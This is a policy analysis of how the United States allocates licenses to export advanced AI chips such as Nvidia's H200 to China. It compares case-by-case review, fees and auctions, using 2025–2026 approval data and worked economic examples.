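# Auctions, Fees and Case-by-Case Review for Allocating Licenses to Export Controlled AI Chips

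## How the United States licenses exports of advanced AI chips

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named destination or buyer. Companies need a US license to send China the chips that train and run the largest AI models. For years officials rejected nearly all requests for the strongest chips, but since late 2025 they have allowed some sales. Buyers want more chips than the government will approve, so officials must choose which sales to allow. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and its competitor AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and officials approved about 879,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

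### Who applies and who decides

The seller normally applies for the license. If Nvidia wants to sell chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent, Nvidia files the application, names the buyer and the quantity, and vouches for how the buyer will guard the chips. One application can cover a very large order. Only 21 applications covered the 3.4 million chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an average of roughly 160,000 chips each.

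The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or denies licenses to export advanced AI chips. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications and can object. Disputes the departments can't settle go to more senior officials and ultimately to the president.

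### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

BIS sets a review policy in advance for each kind of chip and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject an application unless the applicant shows strong reasons to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits, with no presumption for or against it.

The review policy also affects whether firms apply. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved one class of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It predicted about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. The estimate appears in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that now governs most of the sales in question.

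The January rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second, weighted by the number of bits in each. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip reads and writes its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. Both are powerful, though Nvidia sells better chips elsewhere.

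To get case-by-case review, the seller has to certify several things and back them with data:

- The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will stay within half of what the seller ships for use in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.
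- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips before they leave the country. It can test a sample from each batch.

The seller must also list the remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If an application includes neither the certifications nor a promise to supply them before export, it goes back to the presumption of denial.

If an application meets every condition, officials review it on its merits but don't have to approve it. The conditions determine which sales are eligible but don't rank them. If ten Chinese companies qualify and officials want to supply only three, the rule gives them no method for choosing among the ten.

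The January rule also limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, which is a bit odd. If Tencent ordered H200s for a data center in a third country, the order would still face a presumption of denial, even though the buyer and the chips would be the same.

### Three ways to choose, and the money at stake

Governments have three basic ways to allocate a limited number of licenses. In case-by-case review, officials read the applications and approve the sales they find acceptable. With a fixed fee, the government charges per chip or takes a share of the sale, and licenses the firms willing to pay. In an auction, the government sets the number of licenses and firms bid for them, which determines the price.

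Since August 2025, the United States has combined case-by-case review with a fee. Officials still choose the buyers, but sellers pay the government a share of their revenue.

Whichever method a government uses to allocate licenses, a cap on the quantity that may be exported in a given period creates extra profit that somebody will collect. Economists call this profit quota rent. It arises because the cap makes the good scarce, and it equals the gap between what buyers will pay and what the good would otherwise cost them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip would cost Chinese buyers $30,000 if they could order freely, and that they will pay $45,000 under a cap of 100,000 chips. The quota rent would then be $15,000 per chip, or $1.5 billion in total.

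- Quota rent per chip: $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000
- Quota rent on the whole cap: 100,000 × $15,000 = $1.5 billion

If the licenses are free and Nvidia keeps its price at $30,000, the lucky buyers pocket the $1.5 billion in the form of cheap chips. If Nvidia raises its price to $45,000, Nvidia gets it. A fee moves some of it to the government, and a competitive auction can move most of it. (Real cases are messier, partly because Nvidia has few rivals and already charges well above its costs.)

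Officials cannot tell from any of this which sales are safe. The buyer willing to pay the most may also be the one whose chips do the most security harm, meaning damage to the exporting country or to others that neither buyer nor seller bears. Selling to the highest bidder is usually sensible in an ordinary market but much less clearly so with these chips, and this causes most of the difficulty in designing the allocation.

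### How the policy changed, 2022 to 2026

The rules have moved back and forth.

- October 2022: BIS began to require licenses for exports of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment that makes them, to China. It has expanded the controls since then "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.
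- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within the US limits for China. About three months later it reversed itself, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).
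- August 2025: Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China, in return for licenses.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.
- January 15, 2026: BIS put the H200 and similar chips under case-by-case review, on the conditions above.
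- March 2026: News reports described a draft rule that would have required licenses for AI chip exports worldwide. The administration withdrew it.
- November 19, 2026: An interim final rule on overseas data centers took effect. It also added license requirements for five more countries.

In April 2025, sales of Nvidia's weakened chip for China were halted, and by December the company had permission to sell a far better one there in return for payment. Policy can change this quickly partly because ECRA exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS made the January rule effective the day it came out.

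### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. Before November 2026, US rules already required a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rules were much less clear about someone else's data center in, say, Malaysia that sold computing time to Chinese customers over the internet.

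The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, drew attention to this. US authorities are investigating whether the company diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closes much of that route. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the term.

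"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across sites that work together as one. That is about 570 chips at the top of the range in the January rule, a small installation for companies that order tens of thousands of chips. BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shopping sites and social media, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

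The license requirement can also apply after the sale. If a data center bought its chips to serve other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a license, rather than the original seller. Data centers that were already doing this before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may well challenge them.

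The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up somewhere else. Advanced chips going there now need a license too, unless the buyer is an American company, in which case the seller has to file reports. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. This interim final rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

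The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licenses, apparently didn't draft its own most important rule of 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release.

The rule probably makes license allocation more important. As long as a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad, being refused a license only denies it the advantages of owning chips over renting them. If renting gets harder, companies will probably want licenses more, and data center operators will join chip sellers in applying for them.

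Nvidia has stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for now, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in its third quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on November 17 that the company no longer ships them there and expects no such sales in its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Because a license only permits a sale, the 879,000 approvals are an upper limit on how many of those chips reached Chinese companies, and the true number may be far lower.

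### Who wants more sales to China, and who wants fewer

Lawmakers from both parties want tighter limits on China's access to chips. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, complains of both smuggling and remote access in Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). These lawmakers worry mainly that a cluster that trains a shopping assistant can also train a model for cyberattacks or weapons design. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nvidia and AMD want the revenue, and Nvidia has long argued that if American firms stay out, Chinese developers will build on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, and the United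 States would lose both income for research and influence over the technology. The White House also wants steady relations with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports the new limits on remote access but sees no need for more restrictions on older chips. Much of the disagreement depends on how soon Chinese manufacturers could supply what American firms don't. If they could do it quickly, refusing a license mostly gives away a sale, but if they can't, each H200 adds computing power that China would otherwise lack. The politics may change before anyone answers that question, since analysts in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect the Democratic-led Congress that takes office in January 2027 to push for tighter curbs than the White House wants.

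## Setting the number of chips and defining a license

Before officials decide who gets licenses, they have to decide what one license permits and how many to issue. They must specify the unit of measurement, who holds the license, when it expires, and what happens if the holder wants to sell it or never uses it. Some of these details affect the outcome about as much as the choice between a fee and an auction.

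### An example with five buyers

Suppose the government issues 100,000 licenses for one year, each good for one chip of one model. Buyers hold the licenses. The seller charges everyone the same fixed price, say $30,000 per chip, and doesn't raise it when licenses are scarce. Five Chinese companies want chips:

| Buyer | Chips wanted | License value per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | $12,000 |
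| B | 30,000 | $10,000 |
| C | 40,000 | $7,000 |
| D | 30,000 | $4,000 |
| E | 20,000 | $2,000 |

License value is the most a buyer would pay for the right to buy one more chip, on top of the chip's own price. Buyer A would spend up to $42,000 in all on each of its 40,000 chips. Together the five want 160,000 chips, which is 60,000 more than the cap. (Real companies would value their first thousand chips more than their last thousand, and some would be riskier customers than others. The example leaves out both.)

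### Counting chips or computing power

The simplest license covers one chip of any model under the performance limits. But a strong chip uses up no more of the cap than a weak one, so buyers want the strongest model allowed. Suppose a chip rated at 10,000 TPP (total processing performance) costs $15,000 and one rated at 20,000 TPP costs $30,000. Without a cap, computing power costs the same either way. If a license adds $10,000 to the price of each chip, 10,000 TPP costs $25,000 in weak chips and $20,000 in strong ones. Buyers then switch to the strong chip, and 100,000 licenses that officials may have expected to cover 1 billion TPP cover 2 billion. Similarly, a limit on the number of cars Japanese carmakers could ship to the United States in the 1980s led them to send larger and better-equipped ones.

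Licensing TPP removes this incentive but leaves a smaller one to choose chips with more or faster memory, because TPP ignores memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 do about the same number of calculations per second, but the H200 has more and faster memory and so runs large models faster. Both chips count equally against a TPP cap, so buyers would choose the H200. The January 2026 rule limits this problem by separately capping each chip's memory bandwidth. Officials would also have to revise either kind of cap as chips improve, because a fixed number of chips would represent more computing power and a fixed amount of TPP would cover fewer chips.

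Some critics think national totals are the wrong thing to limit. *Export Controls on AI Chips*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposed country caps, proposes controlling the largest installations instead. These have 100,000 to 400,000 chips, and few companies can build them. The proposal makes sense if the main worry is the training of the most advanced models, but much less sense if it is thousands of smaller military or surveillance uses.

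A cap on shipped chips also doesn't cover rented computing power or hold AI capability constant. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that US chip restrictions pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek toward methods that need far less computing for similar results.

### Seller or buyer

Under current US practice, the seller applies for a license that names the buyer. If Nvidia has a license to sell chips to Tencent, it can't use that license to sell to Baidu, and Tencent can't use it to buy from AMD.

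The quota rent would be divided differently if only sellers or only buyers held the licenses. If Nvidia held 100,000 licenses good for any approved company, it could choose among the five buyers and raise its price until demand fell to 100,000 chips, collecting most of the quota rent. If the buyers held the licenses, Nvidia and AMD would have to compete for their orders, and the buyers would keep more of the quota rent unless the government charged for the licenses.

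Governments have a practical reason to deal with the seller, since Nvidia and AMD are American companies whose records officials can inspect, whereas a Chinese buyer that breaks a condition mostly risks losing future supply. But sellers want to make sales, and according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the license records it released in November 2026 include requests by Nvidia to rely on possible smuggling fronts in its sales to Chinese companies.

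Officials can also limit how many chips each buyer receives, whoever holds the license. In March 2026 the Trump administration was discussing a limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, with AMD's comparable chips counting toward it, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Officials had earlier set an upper bound of about a million chips for China as a whole, according to a copy of the story in The Edge Singapore. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice the proposed limit. A few large companies had filed most of the applications, so under the limit they could have received only hundreds of thousands of chips in total, well short of a million.

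If officials adopted the limit, they didn't apply it in that form to every company. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

### Expiry, resale and unused licenses

BIS normally makes licenses valid for four years, which is a long time for AI chips. A buyer who looked harmless at the start may have taken on military customers by the end, and the government will have committed part of its future cap. Very short licenses, such as six months, favor companies that already have an empty building with power, because sellers book factory capacity months ahead and a data center can take more than a year to build.

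Resale lets buyers correct a poor initial allocation. Suppose officials gave each of the five buyers 20,000 licenses, which uses up the cap exactly. The licenses would be worth $700 million to the companies holding them:

- 20,000 × ($12,000 + $10,000 + $7,000 + $4,000 + $2,000) = $700 million

If the buyers could trade, D and E would sell all their licenses to A, B and C, and the total value would rise to $990 million. C would still want 10,000 more chips after the trades, so the license price would settle around $7,000. D and E would collect about $280 million for 40,000 licenses they got for free, so the initial allocation would still determine who gets the money.

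Pollution markets work this way. The government issues allowances, often for free, up to a cap, and companies trade them. But a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while BIS grants chip licenses partly based on who the buyer is. If E can sell its license to a company BIS hasn't reviewed, BIS's review of E was pointless. Limiting trades to buyers that officials have already approved would keep some of the benefit of trading.

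Unused licenses turned out to be an unexpectedly large issue for the China sales. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne. One reason licenses go unused is that Beijing requires import licenses, which it also grants case by case. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-licensed quantity had to stay outside the mainland. In practice, Chinese officials were setting the number of chips that could enter the mainland.

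The effect of unused licenses depends on when a chip counts toward the cap. If it counts when officials issue the license, one company's unused licenses block everyone else. If A received 40,000 licenses and Beijing let in only 10,000 chips, 30,000 licenses would sit idle while D and E went without. If a chip counts only when it ships, officials can issue more licenses than the cap allows, betting that many will lapse. But shipments would then exceed the cap if Beijing relented and every holder shipped at once. Letting holders use leftover licenses in later years creates the same risk.

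A company might also hold licenses to keep chips from a rival. Officials could discourage this by canceling unused licenses after a few months, or by taking a deposit and returning it when the chips ship. Bornstein and Bedi describe such deposits for bottle recycling and suggest them for AI companies' energy use. These measures aren't worth the effort if officials think every exported chip does harm and treat the cap purely as a ceiling, since they might be happy for licenses to go unused.

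### Half of US sales: the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its US shipments, rather than setting a fixed number of chips. The US total covers the period from the product's launch to the date of the application. The rule's introduction expresses the limit in shipments, while the binding text expresses it in TPP. The two measures should give nearly the same answer because they compare shipments of the same model.

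The limit resembles a method of giving out pollution allowances that Bornstein and Bedi call benchmarking, in which a company's free allowances rise with its output. Here a seller earns half a license for each chip it sells at home:

- Chips allowed to China and Macau = 0.5 × chips of that model shipped in the United States

If a seller has shipped 1.6 million chips of one model in the United States, it may send up to 800,000 to China, and another 100,000 US sales would raise that limit by 50,000. If the seller makes $10,000 more profit for each extra chip it can send to China, every US sale brings it a further $5,000, so it can afford to discount the chip at home to sell more. This matters only if the limit is restricting the seller's exports, and shipments to China so far look much too small for that.

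The formula also prevents Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, as it did with the H20. A model with no US customers has a limit of zero, and the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. As American customers move to newer models, US sales of the H200 will fall toward zero and the limit for China will stop growing.

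Under this rule, the chip's maker holds the right to export a limited number of chips. Each maker's limit depends on its own US sales, and Nvidia and AMD cannot use each other's unused allowance. A company that exports servers containing H200s would presumably need Nvidia's sales figures to complete the certification. BIS still has to approve each buyer, but if it approved more orders than the limit allows, Nvidia would decide which customers to supply.

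Other parts of the certification are meant to keep the chips from the wrong users:

- The seller confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons uses, and describes the buyer's physical security.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone whom the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- The testing laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and sellers using it lose case-by-case review until they find another.

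The military condition is narrower than it sounds because it relies on definitions in the export regulations, which are separate from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Officials approved 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, for four companies on that list (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD). BIS says it will routinely check the certifications for accuracy, but much of the information about what happens inside a Chinese data center comes from the buyer.

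### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, capped chip exports by country. Close allies faced almost no limits, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo were already cut off. Each country in the large middle group got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s for 2025 through 2027, and a country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

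A company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year, or the equivalent, without a license. Chips went to whoever ordered first, and officials did not compare buyers. This saved a great deal of paperwork, but a company could get around the limit by ordering through shell companies. Thirty shells could buy 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than a country's three-year allocation. The Carnegie Endowment recommended cutting the threshold to about 300 chips, which would make smuggling harder but still possible, since the same purchase would take 170 shells.

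It was harder to decide which companies would fill a country's allocation when larger orders exceeded it. ITIF imagined a country with an annual cap of 25,000 chips and three US companies that each apply to ship 10,000. If officials approve applications in the order they arrive, the first two companies get 10,000 each and the last gets 5,000, so each company has a reason to file early, perhaps before finding real customers. ITIF also asked whether a company that had signed a contract for all 25,000 would shut out its competitors before shipping anything. BIS set up a web page showing country allocations, but sellers would also have needed a running count of all companies' sales to know how much of an allocation remained.

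Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the country caps, as long as they put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent in the group overall. An allocation nominally for India, for example, would therefore have limited Indian companies and smaller providers more than Microsoft or Google. The Indian government couldn't hand out the licenses itself, but it could bargain for a larger allocation.

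### Ten percent of US computing power

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary suggesting that the US hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of the US total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Both Chinese-made chips and chips sold into China would count. Moolenaar also wanted to sell China only chips slightly better than the best it can make in quantity, and to use yearly intelligence estimates to set both limits.

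The letter's own figures allow a rough calculation. It puts US deployment at around 14 million AI chips in 2025 and Huawei's production at no more than 200,000. If all chips were equal, which they certainly aren't, and if the limit applied to each year's new chips:

- 10 percent of 14 million = 1.4 million
- 1.4 million − 200,000 made in China = 1.2 million that US companies could sell

BIS approved 879,000 chips in six months, a pace that would use up 1.2 million in about eight months. The proposal would therefore have restricted sales to China considerably less than its "10 percent" suggests, at least before adjusting for chip quality.

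Chinese manufacturers' chips use up this cap first, since the United States can't refuse Huawei a license. Nvidia and AMD share whatever is left, and every chip Huawei adds means one fewer that they can sell. This conflicts with Moolenaar's other aim of keeping China dependent on American hardware. If Chinese production alone reached 10 percent, US sales would have to stop even though stopping them could no longer keep China under the limit. The letter says only that BIS could divide the remainder by approving or denying licenses according to how much they add to China's total. That leaves the choice with officials and probably favors whoever applies early in the year.

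### When a cap is safer than a fee

A cap fixes the number of chips and lets the price of a license vary, while a fee does the reverse. In the five-buyer example, a fee of $5,000 per chip would lead A, B and C to buy 110,000 chips. If every license value turned out $2,500 higher than officials thought, D would buy too and the total would be 140,000. If the values were $2,500 lower, C would drop out, leaving 70,000. With a cap of 100,000, exports would stay at 100,000 in all three cases.

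Whether that steadiness is worth having was the subject of the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Weitzman assumed that the government must choose its policy before it knows exactly what the regulated activity is worth to firms, and compared the expected losses from guessing wrong. Translated to chip exports, with straight-line curves, the result is:

- Δ = σ² × (b − d) ÷ (2b²)

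Δ is the expected advantage of a fee over a cap, in dollars, and σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating license values. With each chip exported, the value of one more license falls by b and the security harm from one more chip rises by d. A fee does better than a cap when b is larger than d, and worse when b is smaller.

To see why, suppose license values turn out $3,000 higher than expected. Exports should then rise somewhat, because the chips are worth more, but not without limit, because harm rises too. The best response is an increase of $3,000 ÷ (b + d). A cap allows no increase at all, while a fee lets exports grow by $3,000 ÷ b, which is too many. The policy that lands closer to the right number wins. With invented slopes, and license values that fall by $1,000 for every 10,000 chips:

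| Rise in harm per chip for every 10,000 chips | Best change in exports | Change under a fee | Change under a cap | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | +25,000 | +30,000 | 0 | Fee, by $36 million |
| $3,000 | +7,500 | +30,000 | 0 | Cap, by $90 million |

The total harm from exports can be very large without making a cap better than a fee. If each chip does $5,000 of harm however many China already has, a $5,000 fee works well. A cap is safer when harm rises steeply once the number of chips passes some level, for example if Chinese developers are just short of the computing power they need for a dangerous model.

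The basic formula understates the case for a cap for two reasons. First, if AI becomes more useful than expected, Chinese companies will want more chips, and each chip will probably also be more valuable to the Chinese military. A fee would then let exports grow just as they became more harmful. Second, the formula counts the buyers' gains as benefits, which a US official may not want to do. If officials count only security harm, a fixed gain to the United States per chip, and government revenue, the advantage of a fee over a cap becomes −σ² × d ÷ (2b²). This is never positive, so a cap does at least as well as a fee, provided that the government sells the licenses for what buyers will pay.

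Nobody has measured d for AI chips, but the available numbers suggest it could be fairly steep for now. The 879,000 chips that officials approved in six months are more than four times the most that Huawei was expected to make in all of 2025, so licenses on that scale could substantially change China's total computing power. If Huawei grows to millions of chips a year, the same exports would add little to China's stock, the harm from one more chip would barely depend on the number licensed, and the case for a fee would improve. The formula also assumes that the cap is low enough to limit sales. Chinese import limits have held sales far below the approvals, so the US cap has had very little effect.

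## Deciding applications case by case

Officials usually allocate export licenses without setting a price. They read an application, consult other departments, and approve all, part or none of it. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after President Trump's H200 announcement, Nvidia applied to ship 445,000 of the chips to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

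### From filing to decision

Besides the buyer and the quantity, an application gives the intended use and names any company that will handle the chips on the way, such as a firm that builds them into servers. For the H200, Nvidia also has to supply the certifications in the January 2026 rule. That rule came out while the Tencent request was pending, so Nvidia presumably had to add to its file. A BIS licensing officer checks the application and sends it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Executive Order 12981, from 1995, sets the timetable:

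| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| BIS refers the application to the other departments | 9 |
| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 |
| A department that objects can appeal | 5 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 |
| A department can appeal again | 5 |
| The Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet secretaries, votes | 11 |
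| A department can appeal to the president | 5 |

This adds up to 90 days, not counting the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers or investigating the buyer abroad. A department that sends no recommendation in its 30 days is treated as having no objection. The departments usually agree early, so the later steps rarely matter. When they disagree, the committee chair, who works for the Commerce Department, hears the arguments and decides alone. Another department can appeal if a senior official signs the appeal. Each department has one vote on the two higher bodies, so Commerce can be outvoted there.

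If BIS plans to refuse, it tells the applicant why, as far as secrecy allows, and gives it 20 days to respond.

In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled about 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds and took roughly six weeks on average. Review of the H200 took longer, with BIS having approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries by May 11, 2026, 143 days after Nvidia's December filing. Nvidia says the review and licensing process lasted more than half a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

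### Conditions and later checks

BIS can attach conditions to a license, for instance on who may use the chips and whether the buyer may move them. It can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice.

After the chips arrive, American officials can visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be. BIS does more than a thousand of these end-use checks a year worldwide. In China, the Ministry of Commerce must agree to a visit and sends its own staff. To discourage stalling, BIS announced in October 2022 that if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, the company goes on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can go on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license for most US technology.

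Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they can't easily tell what the chips computed last month.

### Approvals and deliveries, December 2025 to November 2026

The best record of how officials have used this process is the BIS summary that the House committee published, dated May 11, 2026. Across the 21 applications, BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested, or 26 percent:

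| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All others | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports two opposing interpretations of these numbers. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said BIS seemed to be approving "about one out of every four" and so was being selective. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies got over 30 percent of the chips, and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review.

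The 26 percent is weak evidence of careful review. A seller who expects officials to cut its request can ask for more than it needs. Officials can also cut requests by applying the same limit to everyone, without judging any buyer. Alibaba's approval exactly matches the 75,000-chip limit that officials discussed in March, and Tencent's is double that, which looks more like a formula than a separate judgment of each company's needs.

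BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped", and deliveries since then have been small:

- On February 24, David Peters, who heads export enforcement at Commerce, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- In August, the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. James put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips.
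- By November, H200s were piling up in Hong Kong, still waiting for Beijing's approval.

Nvidia's sales give a rough upper estimate. If each chip brought in $30,000, which is a guess, the $2.4 billion in sales Nvidia reported for its third quarter would amount to 80,000 chips, or about 9 percent of the approvals through May. Some of those chips may be in Hong Kong or in data centers outside China.

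### The argument for letting officials choose

The argument for discretion is that officials can weigh how much harm each buyer could do with the same chip, use secret evidence about buyers, and attach conditions or reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong. A fee or an auction does none of this on its own.

Harm clearly depends on the buyer, but the rest of the argument for discretion is weaker than it may seem. A government can act on secret evidence by blacklisting a company without publishing its reasons, as it already does with the Entity List, and then let everyone else pay or bid. It can also attach conditions to a license bought at auction. Case-by-case review adds something when an official has to judge a particular order, for example whether 445,000 chips is plausible for the stated use, or why the chips are passing through an unknown firm.

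How much that judgment is worth depends on how accurate it is. Suppose 100 companies apply for the same number of chips, and 10 of them would pass the chips to the military. Officials refuse 6 of those 10, and also refuse 18 of the 90 harmless companies by mistake. They approve 76 companies, 4 of them dangerous. Let H be the harm from a sale to a dangerous company and G the gain from a sale to a harmless one:

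- Approve everyone: 90G − 10H
- Refuse everyone: 0
- Review each application: 72G − 4H

Review beats approving everyone if H is more than 3 times G, and it beats refusing everyone if H is less than 18 times G. So there is a wide range in which it's the best of the three. But if officials refused the same 24 companies' worth of applications at random, they would catch only 2.4 dangerous companies on average, and the range would vanish. Approving everyone would be better whenever H was below 9 times G, and refusing everyone whenever it was above. (This leaves out the cost of the review itself, and assumes officials don't learn from their mistakes.)

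### Can officials predict what a buyer will do?

The House committee says that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the named buyer, as "low". That isn't surprising if the sellers chose the ratings. But officials can't use a rating to choose among buyers if it is the same for all of them, so they would have had to find the differences some other way.

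Commerce may have made a fairly basic error in at least one case. The New York Times reported that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with empty offices and ties to the blacklisted firm Wise Road, to assemble servers containing H200s, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). New Matrix and another company, Maginfra, appear on several of Nvidia's applications. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, calls both "fake companies", though he spoke of BIS's approval of sales to them as unconfirmed. Neither company answered CNBC's request for comment. If the report is right, someone could have found the empty offices by visiting.

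Even a careful review can go out of date. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law. A listing means that another part of the government came to see the company as riskier while its license was still valid, though it doesn't prove that the company would use its H200s for military work.

Officials may do better than the public cases suggest. The public rarely sees their successes, because a refused application seldom makes the news and the evidence behind the refusal may be classified. Someone with access to the refused applications could check whether those companies later turned up in smuggling cases more often than the approved ones. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how good officials' predictions are.

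### Do they have the staff?

BIS has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years. They handle export licensing and enforcement for everything from machine tools to pathogens and receive tens of thousands of license requests a year, so they can spend little time on most applications.

But 21 applications is few enough that a team of ten could spend weeks on each, and the chips involved are worth billions of dollars. If the review of New Matrix was poor, a general shortage of licensing officers probably doesn't explain it. The shortage is more serious for work that has to be done abroad. As of 2024, BIS had only about a dozen officers overseas, and only one covered Southeast Asia, where U.S. officials now worry most about diversion.

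Poor management can waste the staff an agency has. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, some former Commerce officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. These are complaints from people who left, and they concern enforcement more than licensing. But license reviewers depend on enforcement staff to find out which buyers have cheated before.

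### Do similar applicants get the same answer?

The published totals don't show why Tencent got twice as many chips as Alibaba. Tencent may have presented better safeguards, or its subsidiaries may have counted as separate buyers. The January rule has no criteria for deciding how many chips each buyer gets, so there is no standard to compare the decisions with.

Licensing decisions have been inconsistent over time. Nvidia's H20 didn't change between the April 2025 ban and its reversal, and the likely customers presumably didn't either, so the outcome of an application depended mostly on when officials decided it. Other agencies have milder versions of the problem. Lemley and Sampat found in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012) that experienced US patent examiners grant more patents than inexperienced ones, though they all apply the same law.
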